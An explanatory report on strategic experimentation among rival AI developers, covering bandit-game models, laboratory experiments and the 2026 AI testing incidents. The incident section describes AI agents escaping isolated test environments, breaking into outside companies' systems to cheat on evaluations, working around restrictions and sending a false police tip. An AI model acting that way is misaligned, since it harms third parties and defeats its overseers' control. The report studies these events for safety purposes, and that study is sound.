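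A rival may also doubt a developer's reports if they show no faults at all after years of heavy use. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons program. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty measurements.

### Which conditions an AI race meets

Rival AI developers can easily meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition on priors, since each only has to give some probability, however small, to whatever the other considers possible. But they don't all see the same data, and hidden use and hidden accidents can make even developers with identical priors disagree. Their data is also limited, because a race may last only a few years and a catastrophe could end it.

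The standard model assumes that everyone knows what the signals mean, which is clearly false, since nobody has a good estimate of the accident rate of a dangerous AI system. But that doesn't make the fragility theorem the best explanation for disagreement in a race. The theorem concerns tiny doubts and an endless record. It also assumes that the order of the signals carries no information, but a year without accidents is different evidence when the system is new than when it is old. Doubts about whether evidence from today's systems applies to tomorrow's are large, and as the case of A and B shows, they lead rivals to disagree within a few years.

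### The optimist goes first

In the earlier accident example, the safe option costs 1 a year and a lone developer uses the technology if p is below 0.83. Suppose two rivals agree about what the evidence means, but A's estimate of p starts at 0.60 and B's at 0.90. If each follows the lone-player cutoff, A uses the technology while B watches. After just under three years without an accident, B's estimate falls to 0.83 and B joins. By then, A's estimate has fallen to 0.45.

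This is a rule of thumb and not an equilibrium, because neither developer considers what it could gain by letting the other continue alone, and B could gain a lot. By Keller and Rady's formulas, a developer whose rival takes the full risk should join only when its own estimate falls to 0.64, so B should wait about eight years instead of three.

If A waited, neither developer would learn anything, because B won't start on its own at 0.90. A starting at once and B waiting eight years are best replies to each other. With Keller and Rady's payoffs, this is an equilibrium if each developer knows the other's prior and can see the other's use.

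A therefore supplies all the information for eight years, and B gets most of the benefit. B estimates that the arrangement lowers its expected cost from 1.00 to 0.95, while A estimates that B's eventual arrival lowers A's cost only from 0.72 to 0.71. A would do better with a rival as confident as itself, since two developers at p = 0.60 each expect a cost of 0.67. B benefits from A's use of the technology but thinks A is making a mistake, because at B's belief of p = 0.90, using the technology alone has an expected cost of 1.08, more than staying safe.

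Disagreement can get learning started. A developer with an estimate of 0.60 facing a rival, B, at 0.90 puts all of its operations at risk. If both were at 0.75, the average of those estimates, each would at first put only 31 percent of its operations at risk while it waited for the other. The advantage is temporary, though, because two developers at 0.75 would both be taking the full risk after 2.4 quiet years, when B would still have more than five years to wait.

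When rivals disagree, the most optimistic one decides when the risk begins. If several developers make honest but imprecise estimates of the same danger, the lowest estimate is more likely than a typical one to be too low. In this example, an estimate that is too low mainly hurts the developer that made it. If an accident also harmed the others, they would face a risk they considered too high, and B could no longer watch without risk to itself.

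### A prize for being first

The division of labor between A and B also depends on B losing nothing while it waits. Suppose instead that A's use of the technology takes business worth x a year from B until B joins or an accident stops A. The estimate at which B joins then rises from 0.64 to 0.64 × (1 + x), by the same calculation.

| Business lost per year of waiting | B joins when p falls to | Years B waits |
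|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 6.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 |

If the loss is 0.4 a year, B joins immediately, although it would never use the technology at 0.90 if alone. Its expected cost is back at 1.00, so it gains nothing from A's experience. If the technology is dangerous, B's chance of having the first accident rises from 10 to 50 percent. A's optimism has drawn B into the race even though B is much more worried about the danger and has not changed its mind.

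### Bandit games with unequal players

In *Social learning via actions in bandit environments*, Narayanan (2022) solves a game in which players know that their priors differ. As in Renault and colleagues' model, a single success proves that the risky action is good, and players see each other's actions but not the results. Narayanan looks for equilibria in which each player tries the risky action until a planned date, then stops if it has had no success. When a player stops, the others infer that all its trials failed.

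The most optimistic player always stops last or ties for last. If a player who started out less optimistic were the last to continue, it would have seen more failures of its own and would have nobody left to influence. If continuing were still worthwhile for that player, it would be worthwhile for the most optimistic one too.

A less optimistic player may keep trying longer than it would alone. In one example, a player who would stop after three failures if alone makes a fourth attempt. Stopping would reveal its failures and soon discourage two players who are more optimistic, and it wants to see their results. The most optimistic player has no such motive and never keeps trying longer than it would alone.

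When trials can produce accidents instead of successes, the optimist is the first to start rather than the last to stop, as in the example of A and B. Narayanan's model also leaves out harm to rivals, and apart from particular examples, its existence proof covers only priors that are equal or close together. The model also shows that if players can sign contracts before they begin, the most optimistic one buys all the others' future payoffs, because it values them most, and then runs all the trials as it sees fit. Narayanan suggests this is one reason established firms buy start-ups. In a race with a shared danger, such contracts would give control of everyone's risk-taking to the developer least worried about the danger.

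Players can also differ in ability while sharing the same belief. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2019) gives one player better technology for finding out whether the risky arm is good, just as a multinational oil company might have better drills than a local firm. In one example, the weaker player finds successes 10 percent less often. The stronger player keeps experimenting until the probability that the arm is bad reaches 0.65. The weaker player stops at 0.51 and watches, although it would continue until nearly 0.6 if it were alone.

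Both players can follow simple cutoffs like these in equilibrium only if their abilities differ enough. That equilibrium then gives them the highest combined payoff of any Markov perfect equilibrium, because whenever only one player explores, it is the better explorer. Equally able players must swap the roles of pioneer and free-rider at least once.

A large enough difference in ability determines who goes first, much as a difference in belief does between A and B. Players who differ in ability agree on the odds, and both can see why the stronger one should lead. But when players differ in belief, the optimist leads whether or not it is better at testing.

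### Proving a rival wrong

Rivals who disagree have another reason to experiment, because each expects the evidence to move the other's estimate toward its own. Suppose A puts the probability that the technology is dangerous at 0.60 and B puts it at 0.90. A is about to use the technology for five years while B watches. An accident would raise both estimates to 1, while five years without one would lower A's to 0.36 and B's to 0.77. Based on their current estimates, A expects B's to fall to 0.86 on average, and B expects A's to rise to 0.72 on average.

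Bonomi studies this motive in a team whose members share the benefits of success. In each of two periods, members choose how hard to work with a technology that yields either high or low returns. More effort makes a breakthrough more likely, and a breakthrough reveals whether the technology's returns are high or low.

For example, suppose a breakthrough is worth 0.3 if the technology is good and 0.1 if it is poor, both periods count equally, and each team member enjoys the full value. An optimist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is poor, and a sceptic thinks there is a 70 percent chance. Bonomi's model implies that the optimist's effort in the first period is 0.29 with a fellow optimist and 0.32 with a sceptic, because a breakthrough would persuade the sceptic to work harder later. The sceptic's effort is 0.17 with a fellow sceptic and 0.15 with an optimist, because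 it expects a breakthrough to discourage the optimist. Mixing raises the optimist's effort by more than it lowers the sceptic's, so a manager with two optimists and two sceptics gets more output from two mixed teams than from two like-minded ones.

Rivals in a race may lack this motive. Bonomi's earlier version, *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023), notes that players have no incentive to persuade each other when each is better off if the other doesn't succeed. A developer that would lose customers to a newly confident rival has reason to use its technology without publicizing its clean record. Bonomi's players also learn nothing from a period without a breakthrough, so the model doesn't cover persuasion by a clean record.

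Opponents can still have this motive if each is affected by the other's decisions. In *Policy experimentation, political competition, and heterogeneous beliefs*, Millner, Ollivier and Simon (2014) consider two political parties that both want what is best for voters but disagree about, for instance, how much damage pollution will do. The party in power chooses a policy now and may lose the next election. A more intensive policy, such as allowing more emissions, is more likely to reveal the truth. If it does, the two parties will agree on what to do next.

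When policy has a strong enough effect on learning, both the party that expects severe damage and the one that doesn't experiment more in power than they would if they were sure to stay there. Each would rather settle the question than risk handing power to an opponent it thinks is wrong. A developer that would be harmed by its rival's mistakes might take extra risk for the same reason.

*Machiavellian experimentation* (Xie and Xie, 2017) models decisions that need everyone's consent. Opponents of a new policy may agree to try it because they expect it to fail, which would prove them right and increase their power. In an AI race, a worried developer or official could tolerate a rival's test for the same reason, but only if they think they would survive the failure.

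### When the worried leave

A developer is itself a group of people with different priors. Gieczewski and Kosterina (2023), in *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, study an organization whose members can leave at any time and whose median member chooses between a safe policy and a risky one. The risky policy can succeed only if it is good, so a period without success makes everyone more pessimistic. But it also makes the most pessimistic members leave, and those who stay can be optimistic enough to continue the risky policy.

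Suppose people's priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A good risky policy yields 4 a year on average, the safe policy yields 1.1, and a person who leaves earns 1 elsewhere. Let the unit of time be the average wait for a success under a good policy. Gieczewski and Kosterina's updating formula gives the following estimates of the probability that the risky policy is bad.

| Time without a success | Share of people who are members | First median member's estimate | Current median member's estimate |
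|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The first median member would want to stop when its estimate passed 0.73 or somewhat later, but it leaves the organization soon after that point. The current median member's estimate never rises above 0.60, so the organization never abandons the risky policy, however long the policy fails. In the paper, this always happens if leaving is almost as attractive as staying under the safe policy.

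Gieczewski and Kosterina report that the risky policy can also persist forever when the news is bad news. A suggestive but inconclusive accident could then drive the most worried people out of a company and leave it under the control of those whose beliefs had hardly changed. The company's policy would respond less to the evidence than any one member's opinion does. Control by investors who hold shares in all future profits can correct this, because a shrinking group of optimists eventually can't afford to hold all the stock, and more pessimistic investors take over.

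## What people do in laboratory games

The models assume that players calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested parts of this with students and online volunteers who play for small sums. People let others take the risk, though less precisely than the models predict. In a race, they also tend to take more risk after a rival does, even if they can learn nothing about the danger from the rival's choice.

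### Watching a partner experiment

In *Bandits in the lab* (2021), Hoelzemann and Klein tested the breakthrough model of Keller and colleagues on 100 people at a university in Sydney. Players could switch at any time between a safe option that paid 10 points a second and a risky one. A good risky option paid 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average, and a bad one never paid. Players knew that p, the probability that the risky option was bad, started at 0.50. Each game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average. Everyone played six games in a fixed group of two or three and could see the other members' choices and payoffs.

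In half the groups, the risky option was either good for every member or bad for every member, so players could learn from each other. In the other half, the computer drew each member's option independently, so a partner's results carried no information. A player who learns only from their own results should use the risky option until p reaches 0.77. In the Markov perfect equilibria, pairs who can learn from each other start leaving the risk to one another when p is about 0.66.

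| | Pairs, linked | Pairs, independent | Threes, linked | Threes, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the risky option, all beliefs | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| Use when p is too low for free-riding to pay | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Use where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one player taking the risk | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Players who started risky and switched to safe at most once | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |

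The first row doesn't prove free-riding, because players who see each other's failures become pessimistic sooner. The 27-percentage-point gap in the third row is better evidence, since that row compares players with similar beliefs. But linked players also held back in the second row, where the risky option was the better choice whatever their partners did, so part of their reluctance was not the calculated free-riding in the model. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players meant to hold back later and misjudged when to start. Between the second row and the third, linked players cut back significantly more than independent ones in pairs, but not in groups of three.

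Linked pairs took about as much risk in total as predicted. The equilibria for these particular games implied about 60 percent use of the risky option, and the observed figure was 59 percent. In Hörner and colleagues' best equilibrium with threats, everyone takes the risk up to the lone-player cutoff, so linked pairs playing it would have behaved like independent pairs. Instead, members of linked pairs took turns, switching options about three times a game, compared with less than once in independent pairs. This is only qualitative evidence for the Markov equilibria, but it makes free-riding look less like a by-product of restricting the analysis to Markov strategies.

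Players understood that their partners' results mattered. Eye tracking showed that players in linked pairs directed 39 percent of their glances at the partner's payoffs, compared with 14 percent in independent pairs. Linked pairs also earned 20 percent more than independent ones, and linked groups of three earned 45 percent more.

People were worse at giving up the risky option. In the two games that lasted long enough to test this, independent players still used it between 66 and 76 percent of the time after p had passed 0.77, when they should have stopped completely. Hoelzemann and Klein cite an earlier test of the one-player game, by Hudja and Woods, in which people explored too little, so it isn't settled which way people tend to err.

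The only news in the experiment is a breakthrough, so the experiment can't test the encouragement effect or how people respond to a lack of accidents.

### Two periods and three kinds of player

In Hoelzemann and Klein's game, players have to work out whose turn it is to take the risk. *Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2009) removed that problem by offering the two players different payments for staying safe. In each of 20 rounds, 52 people in pairs chose twice between a fixed payment and three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls. Each red ball paid $5, so a player who knew nothing about the urn should have expected $7.50 from three draws. The fixed payment was $4, $8 or $12. Both players knew each other's fixed payment, and both saw any first-period draws before choosing again.

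A $4 player should draw in the first period and a $12 player should not, whatever the partner does. The $8 player's choice depends on the partner. Drawing costs this player 50 cents on average, but the information is worth $1.25 in the second period. The $8 player should therefore stay safe and watch when paired with a $4 player, who will draw anyway, but should draw when paired with a $12 player, who won't.

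| Own fixed payment | Partner's fixed payment | Equilibrium choice | Share who drew in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Draw | 95% |
| $8 | $12 | Draw | 47% |
| $8 | $4 | Stay safe | 22% |
| $12 | $8 | Stay safe | 2% |

The $8 players took the risk more than twice as often when nobody else would, which is hard to explain without some strategic free-riding. Even then, they chose the safe option more than half the time. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information and then behave strategically given that low valuation. A later article by the same three, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), also reports a bias toward too little experimentation and a significant strategic effect.

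These mistakes cost little. Under the game's payoffs, an $8 player gained only 75 cents by drawing when the partner stayed safe, and 36 cents by staying safe when the partner drew. A wrong choice cost a $4 or $12 player roughly $4, and those players rarely made one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people would judge the value of information if a lot depended on it.

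In the second period, players drew more often after seeing more red balls, as they should. But when the results were bad enough to make the fixed payment the better choice, $4 players still drew 38 percent of the time. Given the same evidence, players who had drawn in the first period were about 20 percentage points more likely to draw in the second than those who had stayed safe. Boyce and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, a reluctance to accept evidence against one's earlier choice. The players who drew in the first period may instead have been more optimistic from the start, since nobody told them how likely each mix of balls was.

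### A race in which players know the risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) offered a prize for being first, which neither bandit experiment has, but participants knew the risk. People recruited online played companies in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

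Only a winner or a tied player could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability. The three treatments differed only in this maximum, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Under these rules, a small lead is worth many points. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race with a 10 percent risk of a setback and expects 99 points. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe expects only 12 points.

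Of 471 people recruited, 338 entered the main analysis. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer choices at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. The results also did not support their prediction that people's general attitude to risk would matter. The 10 percent treatment was added later, and it differed modestly from the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation.

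The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis. The most reliable pattern in that analysis is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, after adjusting for the player's own last move and position in the race.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed model, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the model leaves out the player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same model estimates more risk-taking by those further ahead. A simpler model, which assumes that position affects everyone equally, also gives a weak estimate in that direction.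 The effect of position is hard to interpret because players who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

The design also rules out learning about the danger, because the screen showed each player's accumulated risk throughout and no setback could happen before the race was over. People still tended to follow a rival's Unsafe choice, even though it gave them information only about the rival, not the hazard. If real developers loosen their precautions after a rival does, that alone would not show that they had learned from the rival's experience.

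### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself, and compared their choices with those of 340 of the human participants. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe in each treatment. Its human figures exclude the first round.

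| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models responded to the stated risk more than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but an average can hide large differences in how players behave. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the people, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them.

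Telling a language model to act as a risk-loving executive rather than a very cautious one raised its use of Unsafe by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured risk attitudes, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. A simulated race between language models may therefore mainly reflect the persona its designer wrote into the prompt.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. For now, language models are a poor substitute for human players in experiments like this, and the study is even weaker evidence about the companies that build them.

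### An experiment with accidents and a shared loss

None of these experiments combines an unknown hazard, news from accidents and a loss that falls on both players.

| Experiment | Is the risk unknown? | What players can learn from | Prize for being first? | Does one player's failure hurt the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoelzemann and Klein | Yes | Breakthroughs | No | No |
| Boyce and colleagues | Yes | Good and bad draws | No | No |
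| Fernández Domingos and Han; Pham and colleagues | No | Nothing about the risk | Yes | No |

Laboratory games about shared resources with an unknown tipping point, like the reservoir in Diekert's model, may come closer.

A suitable design could reuse the numbers from Keller and Rady's accident model, with each round standing for a quarter of a year. In each round, two players decide how much of their business to move to a risky technology. The safe option costs 1 a round and an accident costs 40. A dangerous technology causes an accident in 5 percent of rounds when fully used, and a harmless one never does. The game has a 1.25 percent chance of ending after each round. Players know that p starts at 0.75.

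As in Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, half of the pairs would share one type of technology and half would have independent types. If each player is harmed only by its own accidents, players with independent types should use their technologies fully from the first round. Players who share a type should start at 31 percent of full use and reach 100 percent after about ten rounds without an accident, so the gap between the two groups should be widest at the start. The independent pairs are essential because the race experiment suggests that people may follow a rival even when they have nothing to learn from it.

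The experimenters could also ask players for their estimates of p. Ten quiet rounds of full use by two linked players should lower p from 0.75 to 0.52, and a larger fall in the estimates would mean that players infer too much from quiet rounds. Hoelzemann and Klein chose not to show players the correct belief because it might steer them. Asking for estimates might also steer them, so the experimenters should ask only some of the pairs.

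The encouragement effect would be harder to detect, because the extra use it predicts is so small that ordinary mistakes would swamp it.

In a second version, both players would lose 40 after every accident. The theory does not predict a single outcome here, since Pitsuwan's game has both cautious and preemptive equilibria, but the experiment could show which kind people reach. A third version would add a prize for the player who had used the technology most. Running it with and without the shared loss would test Tan's claim that a catastrophe that hurts both rivals equally does not slow a race.

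## What the AI incidents of 2026 taught rival developers

In 2026 several AI developers had accidents that did real but limited damage. Rivals could learn from these accidents about a danger they may share without suffering the damage themselves, as Airbus could from the battery fires on Boeing's 787. The companies' own statements make it fairly clear who acted on this information, but it is much harder to establish what anyone came to believe.

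The best-known accident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with reduced safeguards. The AI agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

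In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude models had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

### Who checked their own systems

OpenAI (2026) confirmed on July 21 that its models were behind the break-in. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations and began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search was a response to OpenAI's accident. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The two organizations Anthropic had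 managed to contact hadn't noticed. It later urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

This is the best-documented case of one developer learning from another's accident, but it differs from the learning in strategic experimentation models, where a rival's accident is itself the evidence. OpenAI's accident gave Anthropic a reason to search its own files, which already contained evidence.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had skipped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

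Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, with closer monitoring and new rules for outside testers. Anthropic's own models had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. OpenAI's had broken out of a closed environment, and Anthropic says it learned from OpenAI's disclosure that it also had to strengthen the environment itself.

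Anthropic also learned from the details OpenAI published. It built simulations based partly on those details and ran several models in them. A model it had deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating attacked simulated outside systems, while the publicly available models it tested didn't misbehave to the same degree. A bare announcement of an accident would have been much less useful for designing these tests.

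Some of Anthropic's precautions came before the July incidents, however, so the incidents can't explain them. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and it began a company-wide security effort that eventually moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

Other organizations made changes after accidents that directly involved them. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, stopped giving models internet access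 by default in hacking tests after its own accident with a Claude model.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a Google vice president who said that her team had worked with the outside tester on changes to the tester's procedures, but she did not describe any change to Google's own procedures.

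These companies' statements are evidence of learning from accidents but not of the free-riding in the models, because none of the companies describes holding back so that a rival would take a risk first.

### How long the news took

A rival can learn from an accident only after hearing about it. The delays in 2026 ranged from less than two weeks to more than seven months.

| Accident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public did |
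|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | July 10–12 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September 9 |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July, according to the tester | September 18 |

Anthropic published its first three incidents within a week of finding them, so most of the delay in its cases came before it knew about them. Google confirmed its incidents only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them, about seven weeks after the tester says it notified the companies. On July 18, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, a smaller incident that came to light in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

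OpenAI's quick announcement followed an earlier delay. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the break-in while it was happening.

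Rivals also had little information at first. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes others in the industry pressing for a fuller account. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only one week of events.

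### Why one accident can alarm one observer and hardly move another

Suppose an observer puts the probability p that current AI development could lead to a catastrophe at 0.30. The observer expects an incident like July's at a rate of 0.5 a year if AI is dangerous in this sense and 0.1 a year if it isn't. The incident then multiplies the odds of danger by five under the updating rule for accidents, which raises p to 0.68.

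A second observer also starts at 0.30 and agrees about the first rate, but thinks careless testing would cause 0.4 such incidents a year even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. The odds then rise by only a quarter, and p reaches 0.35.

The two observers agree on what happened and on how often dangerous AI would cause accidents like this, but they disagree about how often AI that could never cause a catastrophe would cause them. These rates are invented.

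Anthropic's public explanation of the incidents changed over time. On July 30 it described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as intended. A month later it attributed those incidents and the UK institute's to problems with operational security and to two alignment problems. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and said it thought such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use.

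In the example, an observer who switched from the "careless testing" reading to the more worrying one would raise their belief from 0.35 to 0.68 without any new accident. Anthropic gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how far its own belief moved, if at all.

OpenAI's evidence supports both readings. OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The accident is therefore weaker evidence about products with full safeguards, but developers also run models without those safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

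### One accident or six?

Observers can also disagree about how many accidents there were. Counting each incident separately gives six: the Hugging Face break-in, the UK institute's incident, and incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in tests run by an outside company, Irregular. But *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says the last four came from the same problem. If those four count as one, there were three.

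The table applies the updating rule to both observers and ignores the quiet time between accidents.

| Accidents counted as separate evidence | Rate of 0.1 if AI is not dangerous | Rate of 0.4 if AI is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 6 | over 0.99 | 0.62 |

Counting six accidents instead of three moves the second observer's belief past one half. Constantin argues that four laboratories independently losing control of their models would reveal something about what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment reveals a problem with managing a supplier. That goes slightly too far, because models from different companies did all attack real systems when they had the chance. The shared fault explains why they had the chance at the same time, but not why, of the Anthropic models in the first three incidents, the oldest carried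 on after recognizing that its target was real and the newest stopped.

Even three may be too many accidents for the first observer to count separately. Multiplying the odds by five for each accident is correct only if the accidents are independent once the observer knows whether AI is dangerous. All three arose in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so an observer who misjudged how often such tests go wrong would repeat the mistake with each accident.

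Late disclosure causes the opposite error. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access in January and April 2026, and Google's did in May, but nobody reported these accidents at the time. If the first observer had treated the first half of the year as free of such accidents, p would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.26.

### Learning, or something else?

That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way of slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for this with White House officials.

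The break-in may have added support for a slowdown, but it didn't start the campaign for one. On June 4, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had asked for a globally coordinated way to pause. It was worried that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

OpenAI has explained its pause in more than one way. In its announcement, the company attributed the pause to the break-in and to early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's safety framework already committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios reported that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training.

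Immediately after the accident, OpenAI suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It didn't conclude that Astra might have critical capabilities until August 7. So the first restrictions were probably a response to the accident, while the later pause could have been a response to either the accident or that conclusion.

Governments also influenced developers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the administration it planned to delay Astra. Anthropic briefed the White House on its October cases, and Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links them to a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026)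 reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A company whose models had been misusing government websites would have good reason to cut off that access whatever it believed about catastrophe.

Customers may also give developers a reason to be careful, though the evidence is thin. Earlier in the year, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A reputation for restraint can evidently be good for business, but that dispute had nothing to do with accidents.

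Anthropic's July search of its own records is the hardest response to explain as politics or marketing. It began within two days of OpenAI's announcement and uncovered accidents that the organizations it reached hadn't noticed. Publishing them was embarrassing, and though Anthropic might have feared that they would come out anyway, it would still have had to infer from OpenAI's accident that its own tests might have gone wrong too.

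That inference was about test environments, and a developer can draw it without becoming more worried about catastrophe. A company that fixes its tests and then trains its next model on schedule may have learned a lot about containment without learning anything that changes p.

Competition also limited how far the companies would go. In February, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic restricted its promise to delay dangerous models to times when it believed it had a significant lead. The petition's signatories acknowledge that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, which is also the central difficulty in Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause as a possible guide for the future, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cites market pressure as one limit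 on how long such efforts will last. By September both companies had delayed or paused some work, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Have estimates of catastrophe moved?

Surveys and forecasting studies measure beliefs more directly than company decisions do, but most of their participants are researchers and forecasters, not the people who run AI companies.

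In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. It published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The group worried about AI consisted of specialists, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. Neither group moved much toward the other over weeks of discussion, after which the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent.

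The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong.

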